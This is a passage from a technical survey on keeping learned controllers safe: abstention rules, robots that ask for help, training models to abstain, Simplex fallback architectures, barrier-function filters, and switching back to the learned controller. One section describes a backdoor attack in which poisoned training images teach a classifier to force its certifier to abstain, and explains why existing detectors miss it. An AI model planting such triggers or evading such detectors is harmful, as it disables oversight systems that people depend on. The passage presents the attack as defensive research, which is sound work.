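For example, suppose that 1% of the training images show rain, but half of the images during operation will. If the model's average cost in training is 1, its cost could be as high as 100 on every rainy image. If abstaining costs 20, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.5, and the system uses the model on all the clear images and about 1% of the rainy ones. It uses the model on every rainy image only if abstaining costs more than 100. This is Chow's comparison with the worst possible cost in place of the expected cost.

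For a whole run, the rule replaces $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ with the expected number of times that $x$ will occur. The limit then covers a long stretch of rain as a whole, which matters because a controller's errors tend to cluster. The rule is hard to apply because it needs the probability of a camera image under both the training and test distributions. Density models estimate the training probability only roughly, and the system has to predict the test probability.

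### Robots that ask

Asking a person for help can be less disruptive than stopping the job, if the question is a good one. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built a system called KnowNo for robots that plan with a large language model. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model may confidently pick the metal one.

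KnowNo has the model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each. Conformal prediction, the method behind the taxiing monitor's threshold, turns these probabilities into a shortlist. The researchers collect 400 example situations, label the correct option in each and record one minus the probability that the model gave it. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st lowest of these 400 scores. If that score is 0.9, the shortlist contains every option with a probability of at least 10%. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter setting, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 examples they collected.)

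If the shortlist has one option, the robot carries it out. If it has more, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one or halts the robot. If the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step, the robot fails only when the correct option is missing from the shortlist, which happens in at most 15% of new situations. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step anywhere in the task, so each run contributes one score, as in the taxiing calibration.

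KnowNo was tested on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75%, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. "Simple Set" adds options to the shortlist until their uncalibrated probabilities add up to a chosen total.

| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
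| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | never |

Help nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting test, but the robot asked at least one question in 92% of the trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so the robot should ask less often when they are clearer. In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target, but the completed tasks fell short of it because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. A robot can also easily meet the guarantee by asking all the time. With GPT-3.5, a weaker planner that favoured some answer letters over others, Ren and colleagues' system still reached the target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

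KnowNo asks for help when it is unsure what the person wants, but a robot in unfamiliar conditions may understand the instruction and still be unable to follow it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses both problems. A robot arm's policy proposes ten sequences of movements, and a learned model of the world predicts the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results in words and compares them with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction again produces a shortlist. If the shortlist contains a single sequence, the arm carries it out. If there are several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to take over the controls and later trains on the corrections.

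On two tasks with a real robot arm, a person had to intervene for 5% to 6% of the steps. A robot that asked for help whenever an ensemble of policies disagreed needed intervention for 16% of the steps on the first task and 26% on the second. Disagreement is a poor trigger here because there are several good ways to grasp a cup. When a person watched the arm and decided when to step in, they intervened for 10% of the steps on the first task and 6% on the second, so most of the advantage over a watching person came from the first task. These rates count a question as one step, however long the person takes to answer it.

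Both systems treat a person's help as reliable, but Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. They used 134 simulated exploration runs to train an alert policy to predict when to ask for help, how much progress the robot would make alone, and how much it would make after a person stepped in. The policy learned to ask mainly when the robot would make little progress alone but a lot with help.

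Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors in ten-minute sessions, while also checking the objects it had detected. The baseline was a fixed rule that raised an alert if the robot barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
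| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Asking fewer, better-timed questions got more done with less effort. But more than a third of the learned policy's alerts did not lead to help that worked. After an alert, the robot took an average of 11 seconds to recover, which was not significantly faster than under the fixed rule. The drifting aircraft cannot wait that long, as a stuck robot can, so asking for help is enough only if the machine is already safe when it asks. Robotaxi companies, whose remote staff advise cars that are unsure how to proceed, also depend on the car being safe when it asks.

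### Learning from a mentor when errors are permanent

If a person answers all of a system's questions, the system should eventually need to ask fewer. Learning algorithms usually learn by trial and error, which is unsuitable when a single error can wreck the machine. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked whether a system can instead learn from a mentor, without ever trying the dangerous actions.

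In this model, the system receives an input at each of $T$ steps and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The system's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps at which the system asks to approach zero as the run gets longer.

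In general this is impossible. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any system that asks less and less often has a regret approaching 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. To show this, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections and choose the correct action independently in each, so the system can't learn about one section by asking about another. It never asks about most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but over a long run a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

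The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a family simple enough to learn by ordinary means. The researchers also assume that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input, with the extra risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. Their algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which limits the number of errors. Before acting, it compares the current input with earlier inputs for which the mentor chose the same action, and it asks the mentor if none is close enough. This limits the harm from any one error. The check is a form of OOD detection, and the analysis gives that practice a theoretical basis.

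Both the regret and the number of questions depend on $n$, the number of dimensions that describe an input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, as the number of steps $T$ grows, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over a million steps, the controller would ask on about 10% of steps with one dimension, about 72% with ten, and about 95% with the 64 numbers that the taxiing monitor's autoencoder used for an image. These are upper limits, and a real system might do much better, but the theory does not guarantee that a controller that works from images will learn to act without help within a practical time.

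Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to systems whose actions permanently change what happens next. Such a system might have to choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't know which is which without outside help. They prove that if the system has a mentor, both its total regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than time, even if it is never reset. This is closer to control than the earlier model, because the system has to do its job well and not only avoid disaster. But in both models the mentor answers before the system has to act, which a person can't do for a vehicle at speed.

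### Training a model to abstain

Chow's rule and KnowNo both determine when an already trained model should abstain or ask for help. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) instead makes abstaining part of the training. Language models often learn by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wild guess therefore never earns less than abstaining. The paper adds a reward $b$ between 0 and 1 for a safe way out, such as answering "I don't know". An attempt with a success probability of $p$ earns $p$ on average, so it is worthwhile only if $p > b$. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 for an error and $1-b$ for abstaining.

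Simply adding the reward did not work. In a maze task, a small network could try to reach a goal or walk down an open passage to a safe square. With $b = 0.1$ it learned to ignore the safe square, and with $b$ at 0.3 or more it soon stopped trying for the goal at all. Standard training changes a model in proportion to how often it still tries the alternatives, so a model that almost always takes the safe way out has almost nothing left to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximized

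$$(1-b)\log p_{\text{success}} + b \log(1 - p_{\text{error}}).$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as the success rate approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model away from giving up.

In one study, researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and a sentence in each prompt set how cautious the model should be. On AIME, a competition for strong American school students, the most cautious setting ($b = 0.8$) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

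Both can be true because the model started with a 79.1% error rate. It was solving at most 21% of the problems, so almost all the answers it gave up were wrong. In the cautious setting it must have declined at least 73% of the problems, and at most two thirds of the answers it gave were right. Chow's rule at $b = 0.8$ would allow only answers with a better than 80% chance of being right. The new objective is more lenient. If the model can solve a problem one time in five, it maximizes the objective by attempting an answer a quarter of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it would never attempt one.

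Two other results are more directly relevant to controllers. The model was trained only on mathematics, but its tendency to abstain carried over to unanswerable questions in subjects such as medicine and history. On those questions, its F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.472 at $b = 0.2$ to 0.677 at $b = 0.8$, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, a model trained with $b = 0.5$ won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained without a reward for playing safe won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Its errors were concentrated late in the game, when gambling was the only remaining way to earn a reward. A delivery robot rewarded only for arriving on time would have the same incentive to gamble.

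The reward scheme and the warning about collapse therefore carry over to control, but much else does not. A Minesweeper board does not change while the model computes a move, and the maze's safe square is always within easy reach. A vehicle may lose its safe option within seconds, and the value of that option depends on the vehicle's state, so a fixed $b$ is wrong for the same reason as a fixed abstention cost. Training also requires many failures, which is practical for a robot only in simulation, and the method comes with no guarantee. The network that may be wrong about an unfamiliar input also determines whether to abstain, so training it to abstain cannot replace a separate monitor.

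### When someone forces the system to abstain

A system that abstains when in doubt gives an attacker a way to disable it. Lorenz and colleagues demonstrated this with *certifiers*, programs that try to prove that no small change to an image would alter a classifier's answer. If the proof fails, the classifier abstains and something else takes over. With an abstention rate of $a$, the average utility of the whole system is

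$$U_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,U_{\text{model}} + a\,U_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Suppose a model has a utility of 1 and the fallback used when it abstains has a utility of 0.2. If the model abstains 2% of the time, the overall utility is 0.984. An attacker who raises the abstention rate to 50% reduces the overall utility to 0.6 without causing any wrong answers.

Abstaining slows decisions when a person has to take over. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that people classify inputs about a thousand times more slowly than a model does. If the model takes 5 milliseconds and the person takes 5 seconds, the average time per decision rises from about 0.1 seconds at a 2% abstention rate to 2.5 seconds at 50%.

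For the attack, the researchers planted a *backdoor*, a hidden weakness that a chosen trigger activates. They added a small white square to the corner of 1% of the training images and gave these images random labels. This trained the classifier to make uncertain predictions on images with the square, which made the certifier's proofs fail. The classifier seemed to work normally on ordinary images, so a buyer's tests would have shown little or nothing wrong.

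On German traffic signs, the share of images with a successful proof fell by 16 to 46 percentage points when the square was present. For the most robust type of training, it fell from 83% to 41%, which raises the abstention rate from 17% to 59%. With the utilities in the example, the total drops from 0.86 to 0.53. The largest fall, 95 points, came on handwritten digits when the attacker controlled the whole training process, as a dishonest supplier might. That classifier still labelled 98.6% of the marked images correctly.

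The researchers tried three existing defences against backdoors. Neural Cleanse and a detector for "trojan" networks both search for signs that a trigger pushes the classifier towards one wrong label. Neither found anything, because this trigger doesn't push the classifier towards any label. The third defence, fine-pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. After it removed three quarters of the neurons in one layer, proofs succeeded for 91% of the clean digits but only 38% of the marked ones, up from 16%. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that defenders need new methods, ideally with a proven limit on how often an attacker can force an abstention.

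An attacker may not need a backdoor, because a monitor that reacts to unfamiliar images will probably also react to a strange poster at the roadside. Weather can trigger it too. The formula uses an average rate, which hides how abstentions cluster. A fleet of 100 vehicles that each abstain 2% of the time needs two people on average to answer them, but one storm could make 50 of them abstain at once. Lorenz and colleagues advise designers to build a replacement that can carry the system's full load, not just the occasional hard case, because an attacker can trigger it constantly. That capacity would also help in a storm.

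Kalai and Kanade's guarantee also has a version for attacks, in which an attacker who replaces some inputs adds at most the loss from one abstention per replaced input. Reducing the loss from each abstention therefore limits the harm from forced abstentions, and designers have more control over that loss than over how often an attacker or a storm triggers the monitor. In the example with a 50% abstention rate, a fallback with a utility of 0.8 instead of 0.2 would bring the total back up from 0.6 to 0.9.

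## Falling back: switching to a controller with known guarantees

Withholding the learned controller's decision is least disruptive when a backup controller can take over immediately. The Simplex architecture is the standard design for this.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex began as a way to replace control software without shutting down the machine. Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated it on equipment that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing, in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998). Lui Sha, a coauthor, set out the general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

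An unverified controller normally runs the machine and can be as complex as its designers like. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module, which they also have to verify, chooses which controller's command reaches the actuators. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's paper, Foo gives neural networks as an example of an unverified controller. The unverified controller can also be a person. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient.

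Sha argues for relying on one simple controller rather than several complex ones that vote, because the complex ones must share a limited amount of development effort. In the model on Foo's slides, software of complexity $C$ that receives development effort $E$ runs without failure for a fixed period with probability $e^{-C/E}$. With $C = 1$ and $E = 10$, one program is 90% reliable. If a team splits the same effort among three such programs, each is only 74% reliable, and a majority vote is right 83% of the time, even if the programs fail independently. If the team instead spends half its effort on a core with a tenth of the complexity, that core is 98% reliable, and the critical functions need nothing else.

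For example, a team may have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. It can run the fast program first, under a guard that lets the program reorder items but not change them, and then quickly check whether the result is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. Control commands often can't be checked this way, because nobody can say whether a steering command is "correct". Sha's solution is to check whether the backup controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the system can safely carry out the command, even though its quality is unknown.

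Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller of its own and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. When the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight conditions that the 747-based one can handle.

### The switching rule

The limits that the system must respect are a poor place to switch. Foo compares it to preventing a collision by stopping a car just before it hits the wall. The decision module needs the recovery set, the states from which the backup controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. It hands over control if the learned controller's next action could take the system out of that set. Let $R$ be the recovery set, $u^L_t$ the learned controller's action and $u^B_t$ the backup's. In the notation of the control loop, the actuators receive

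$$u_t = \begin{cases} u^L_t & \text{if } f(x_t, u^L_t, w) \in R \text{ for every disturbance } w \text{ within the assumed bounds,} \\ u^B_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In their survey of such methods, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain why this works. Suppose the system is in $R$ now. If the module accepts the learned action, the next state is in $R$ because the module has just checked that. If it rejects the action, the backup acts and keeps the system in $R$, by the definition of $R$. A system that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves it, whatever the learned controller proposes. Engineers don't have to analyse the neural network, and they can retrain it without redoing the proof.

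Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared, but they take half a second to respond. To stop, the car needs

$$10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 5 + 10 = 15 \text{ metres},$$

so the switch must come at least 15 metres before the obstacle. At twice the speed it must come at least 50 metres before. Because the module looks one step ahead, it actually switches a little earlier. If it makes ten decisions a second and the car is 15.8 metres away, another step at the same speed would leave 14.8 metres, which is too few. The module rejects that step and brakes now, while the car can still stop.

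The recovery set is rarely so easy to find. One method uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling while the backup controller runs. Once the function is below a given level, it stays below it, so the states under that level form a recovery set if they all lie within the limits. For simple linear systems this set is an ellipsoid, and standard optimization software can find the largest one that fits. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, a related kind of proof that only requires the system never to cross a boundary. For chemical plants, which often lack a precise model, Foo's slides suggest that engineers may have to map the set by experiment. The sets engineers can compute tend to be smaller than the true one, so the module often switches earlier than necessary.

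Hobbs and colleagues' main example of a system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, where the pilot is the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

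Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. They had good reason, because one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. To learn when a pull-up counts as a nuisance, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they stopped feeling comfortable. Under the resulting standard, the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain to avoid a crash. The designers also found that letting pilots turn the system off increased trust in it.

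### Changing the action instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch is all or nothing. A *safety filter* instead changes the learned controller's action as little as possible. Most filters use a *control barrier function* $h(x)$, which is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Suppose the system's state changes at a rate of $a(x) + b(x)u$, where $u$ is the action. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

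$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(a(x) + b(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

and from these it picks the one closest to the learned controller's. The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there, so the system may approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but has to slow its approach as it gets near. On the edge itself, $h$ must not fall any further.

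For the braking car, let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle and $v$ the speed, and leave out the half-second delay. The car can stop in time if $h = d - v^2/10$ is not negative. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the barrier condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

$$u \le 5\left(\frac{h}{2v} - 1\right).$$

| Distance at 10 m/s | Highest acceleration the filter allows | What a Simplex switch does |
|---|---|---|
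| 40 m | 2.5 m/s² | nothing |
| 30 m | 0 | nothing |
| 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | nothing |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² | full braking |

The filter intervenes early and gently, while the switch intervenes only at the last moment. A designer can make the filter behave more like the switch by choosing a steeper $\alpha$. With $5h$ instead of $0.5h$, a car can maintain this speed until it is 12 metres from the obstacle.

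To build a switch, designers need a working backup controller, its recovery set and a way to predict the next state. The backup can be anything, even a fixed manoeuvre. A filter needs no separate backup controller, but its designers need a formula for how the action affects the state, and a smooth function $h$ whose safe set always leaves at least one permitted action that the motors and brakes can carry out. Finding a large set of this kind is the hardest part, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The obvious choice of $h$ often fails. If $h$ were the distance to the obstacle, its rate of change would be $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration, so the condition would be the same for good and bad actions. A filter also has to solve a small optimization problem at every step.

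Staying close to the learned action makes sense when the learned controller is competent and only occasionally goes too far. It makes less sense on an unfamiliar input. If an error makes the learned controller steer left all the time, a filter that knows the true position will keep the aircraft on the runway, but it will hold it at the left edge for as long as the error lasts. A backup controller would stop it. (Designers can also mix the two controllers' commands in varying proportions, which is closer to degrading.)

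Aviation regulators are interested in both Simplex and filters because existing certification rules offer no good way to approve a neural network. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers these methods for unmanned aircraft. Its first edition is based on Simplex, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the second also allows for filters. One view is that nearly all the verification work should go into the backup controller, the monitor and the decision logic, so that the advanced controller needs much less.

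F3269 also provides for several backups side by side, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Researchers have not yet settled what the decision module should do when two backups are triggered at once. In one experimental design, the module deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft might enter a no-fly zone while avoiding the ground. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

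### Two reasons to switch

In classic Simplex, the decision module switches controllers when it predicts a safety violation. It treats the current state as known and computes where the next action would lead. An OOD alarm triggers the switch on a different basis, since it concerns the learned model's output rather than the state of the system.

The OOD alarm and the predicted violation catch different errors, so neither can replace the other. Suppose rain makes the network estimate that the taxiing aircraft is on the centre line when it is 5 metres to the left, a metre from the limit. If the decision module uses that estimate, it will approve a gentle left turn, because the turn would be harmless from the centre line. Only the OOD alarm can catch this error. A learned controller can also propose a dangerous action on a familiar image, in which case the only warning comes from the predicted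 violation.

The triggers also differ in whether they guarantee that the backup takes over in time. A switch triggered by a predicted violation happens, by construction, while the backup can still recover. An alarm can come after the system has left the recovery set, so a system that relies only on an alarm may switch too late for the backup's guarantee to hold.

### SODA-MPC: a car among pedestrians

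*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2025) presents a system that switches to a fallback when an out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm goes off. The system's simulated car uses model predictive control (MPC): it plans the rest of its route, carries out the first few steps and then plans again. To avoid a pedestrian crossing the road, the car uses an ensemble of ten small neural networks to predict where that person will walk. The networks base their predictions on the pedestrian's last 14 recorded positions, which cover about 0.6 seconds of movement.

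The anomaly score measures how widely the ten predictions spread in the direction where they differ most. Contreras and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the threshold at the 97th lowest of 100 calibration scores, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Below the threshold, the car plans around the predicted path. Above it, the car ignores the prediction and plans around every point the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 metres per second, roughly the speed of an average person running a short distance. After one second, those points form a disc 9 metres across, wider than the two-lane road in the simulation.

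The researchers ran 20 simulations of about 6 seconds each. The car started at 10 metres per second, with the pedestrian about 40 metres ahead. In ten runs, the pedestrian followed a real recorded path. In the other ten, the pedestrian followed such a path for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car at full speed, a scenario the researchers call "insurance fraud".

SODA-MPC hit nobody in 20 runs, and it got past the pedestrian in 60% of the ordinary ones. A version that always relied on the networks got past in 70% of the ordinary runs but collided with the running pedestrian. A version that always planned for the worst case never collided but consistently failed to reach its destination. Switching therefore kept most of the first version's performance and the second version's safety. Only ten of the runs were hostile, though, so the true collision rate in such runs could be as high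 as 26%, which would still produce ten runs without a collision one time in twenty.

The monitor raised an alarm at 12 of 270 checks on ordinary behavior (4.4%) and at 210 of 230 checks on hostile behavior (91.3%). The 20 misses were the first two checks after the pedestrian turned in each of the ten runs. The networks predict from past positions only, so a change takes some time to show up in their predictions. The car checks about five times a second, so two checks take 0.4 seconds. In that time, a car moving at 10 metres per second and a person running towards it get about 6 metres closer.

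The guarantee is weakest during that delay. Contreras and colleagues calibrated the monitor only on ordinary behavior, so nothing limits how late an alarm can be. The algorithm also does not check beforehand that the cautious planner will have a safe plan when the alarm comes. The simulated car can drive backwards, which helps when a pedestrian is running at it, since the pedestrian would still reach a car that could only brake.

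Contreras and colleagues also used recorded traffic to test the monitor, without the car's controller, on Trajectron++, a much larger prediction model. They counted a pedestrian's path as unusual if any one point on it exceeded the threshold. The monitor flagged 91.7% of 230 altered paths but also 13.9% of 6,230 ordinary ones, although they had calibrated it to a false-alarm rate of about 4% per point. On a city street with many pedestrians in view, such a car would be in its cautious mode much of the time, and the researchers warn that this mode may be too conservative in crowds.

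### A drone in caves

Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, used a density model to trigger the fallback in a simulated four-rotor drone. At each moment, an autoencoder compresses the shape of the surrounding 6-metre cube of cave into 128 numbers, and the density model scores how probable they are. If they are improbable enough, a safety controller takes over from the learned one.

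The learned controller draws 1,024 sequences of rotor commands from a distribution it has learned to adapt to the surroundings, simulates each one and combines the best. It is fast but looks only 50 steps (1.25 seconds) ahead. The safety controller finds a route through open space, covers it with a chain of spheres that contain no rock, and then computes a smooth flight through the spheres. Ward and colleagues also tested an untrained version of the learned controller, which draws its commands from a bell curve around the previous command.

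Two of the four environments were handmade and two were scanned from a real underground course. The researchers trained on one environment from each pair and tested on both, with 100 flights per environment. Each cell gives the success rate and the average time to finish.

| Environment | Learned | Safety | Combined | Untrained sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block (familiar) | 100%, 36 s | 100%, 40 s | 99%, 39 s | 98%, 35 s |
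| Pillars (unfamiliar) | 71%, 28 s | 94%, 60 s | 92%, 51 s | 93%, 37 s |
| Tunnels (familiar) | 88%, 43 s | 93%, 145 s | 92%, 46 s | 90%, 46 s |
| Chamber (unfamiliar) | 76%, 38 s | 86%, 133 s | 84%, 51 s | 78%, 41 s |

The combined controller succeeds nearly as often as the safety controller, and in the two large caves it is about three times as fast. Among the pillars, it clearly succeeds more often than the learned controller (92% versus 71%). In the large chamber, the difference is smaller (84% versus 76%) and could be chance with 100 flights.

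The last column weakens the case for the design. Among the pillars, the untrained method succeeded as often as the combined controller and finished 14 seconds sooner. The two were about equal in the tunnels. The combined controller succeeded noticeably more often only in the chamber, by 6 percentage points. For this task, a controller that learned less might have been a simpler way to handle unfamiliar caves than adding a monitor and a switch.

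The safety controller also failed in 14% of the flights in the chamber. It is more careful than the learned controller but has no proven recovery set, and no switching rule can make the combined system safer than its backup in states where the backup has to fly. Ward and colleagues give two possible reasons why the combined controller does slightly worse than the safety controller alone. The monitor may misjudge some surroundings, or the safety controller may fail more often when it takes over in mid-flight, since this tends to happen close to obstacles or in awkward positions. A recovery set is meant to rule out the second problem.

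### Returning to the learned controller

In early versions of Simplex, once the unverified controller had proposed an unsafe action, it stayed off until a person switched it back on. That makes sense for new software with a bug, which will still have the bug a minute later. But unfamiliar inputs can be temporary, as when rain stops or a drone flies out of a strange cave into a familiar one. A system that stays on its backup after that gives up performance unnecessarily.

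The simplest rule is to return control to the learned controller as soon as the reason for switching has gone, but this can make the system switch back and forth many times a second. Suppose the monitor's threshold is 0.30 and the scores in light drizzle are 0.31, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.29. The system then switches controllers at every step. The same can happen with a predicted violation, when a moment of braking restores just enough room for the learned controller's next command, which then uses it up. Engineers call this *chatter*. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make the ride unpleasant. Chatter cannot make the system unsafe under the Simplex rule, because the module checks every learned action before it reaches the actuators, but a system that switches only in response to alarms lacks that protection.

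One remedy is to *latch* the switch, so that the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed waiting time, a certain position or an operator's decision. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. Another remedy is to leave a margin between the thresholds for switching to the backup and returning from it. In the drizzle example, the system could switch to the backup at 0.30 but return only after the score had stayed below 0.20 for two seconds. SODA-MPC uses neither remedy. In one of its runs, a false alarm put the car into cautious mode, and the car returned to normal as soon as the score fell. This allows quick recovery from false alarms, but a single low score during a real emergency would also give control back to the networks.

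*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives a more detailed method for returning control to the learned controller and adds a way for that controller to improve while the backup is in control. One test system is a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles at up to 0.8 metres per second. It can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 0.2 metres to stop. The designers want it to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle and allow another centimetre for gaps between its distance sensors. At full speed, the backup therefore takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover takes five steps at full speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so it can't need the backup again immediately.

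With that margin, a backup that only braked would never give up control, since the rover would sit in front of the obstacle forever. Phan and colleagues' backup therefore stops, turns to a random safe heading and drives slowly away until it has enough room. (A backup with a single job, such as stopping an aircraft on a runway, leaves the return to a person.)

For two other systems, the researchers used a prediction instead of a distance to decide when to return control. The module simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control if the backup would not be needed in that time. This works if the simulation can produce every input the learned controller takes. It can produce speeds and distances, but hardly what a camera will see in the next two seconds of rain, so a margin and a waiting time are more realistic after an OOD alarm.

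While the backup drives, the learned controller keeps proposing actions, which are not carried out. The system simulates one step of each proposal and uses the result for training, with a large penalty if the step would have left the recovery set. The penalty proved essential in a separate test, in which controllers had to balance a pendulum. Phan and colleagues trained some controllers without it, replacing each unsafe action with the backup's and training on the replacement. All of these controllers went on to propose unsafe actions in every one of 1,000 test runs, while controllers trained with the penalty never did. Apparently, controllers don't learn to avoid unsafe actions if those actions are always corrected without a penalty.

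The rover made 10,000 trips and needed the backup in 456 of them, for about 16 seconds each on average. This gave about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the learned controller without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points at each stage.

| Outcome of 1,000 trips | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the recovery set | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
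| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped much less, probably because they did not focus on the situations in which the rover got into trouble. The researchers had similar success with a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its backup turns off the pump. They deliberately undertrained the controller, which then needed the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs and none of the next 9,600.

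These results show that a controller can learn from its own near misses, but not that it can learn to handle unfamiliar inputs, because the rover faced the same 12 obstacles in training and testing and always had access to its own position. The Simplex proof holds for any learned controller, so it still holds after retraining. A monitor calibrated on the old network's errors may need to be calibrated again, because the new network makes different errors.

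### What "known guarantees" covers

A backup's guarantee is proved for a mathematical model, and it applies to the real machine only as far as the assumptions hold. One assumption, stated by Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, is that the backup takes over in a state from which it can meet its specification. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup or the decision module, and that the backup always runs on time. Even if these assumptions hold, a backup may take too long to bring the system back to where it should be. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing backup designs set no deadline for this.

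The proof also depends on the dynamics model. The car in the braking example needs 15 metres to stop on a dry road. On a wet road that allows only half the braking, it needs 25, and if it still switches to the backup 15 metres from the obstacle, it hits it at about 7 metres per second. Rain could therefore both trigger the OOD alarm and invalidate the backup's guarantee. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can also change how a system moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. They propose a more robust version.

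Engineers can allow for some of this by assuming bounds on the disturbances. If the road may slope downhill by up to 5%, they can plan for braking of 4.5 metres per second squared instead of 5, which adds about a metre to the stopping distance. Wider bounds shrink the recovery set and make the switch happen earlier. SODA-MPC's limit of 4.5 metres per second is one such bound, which covers most pedestrians but not a sprinter or someone on an electric scooter.

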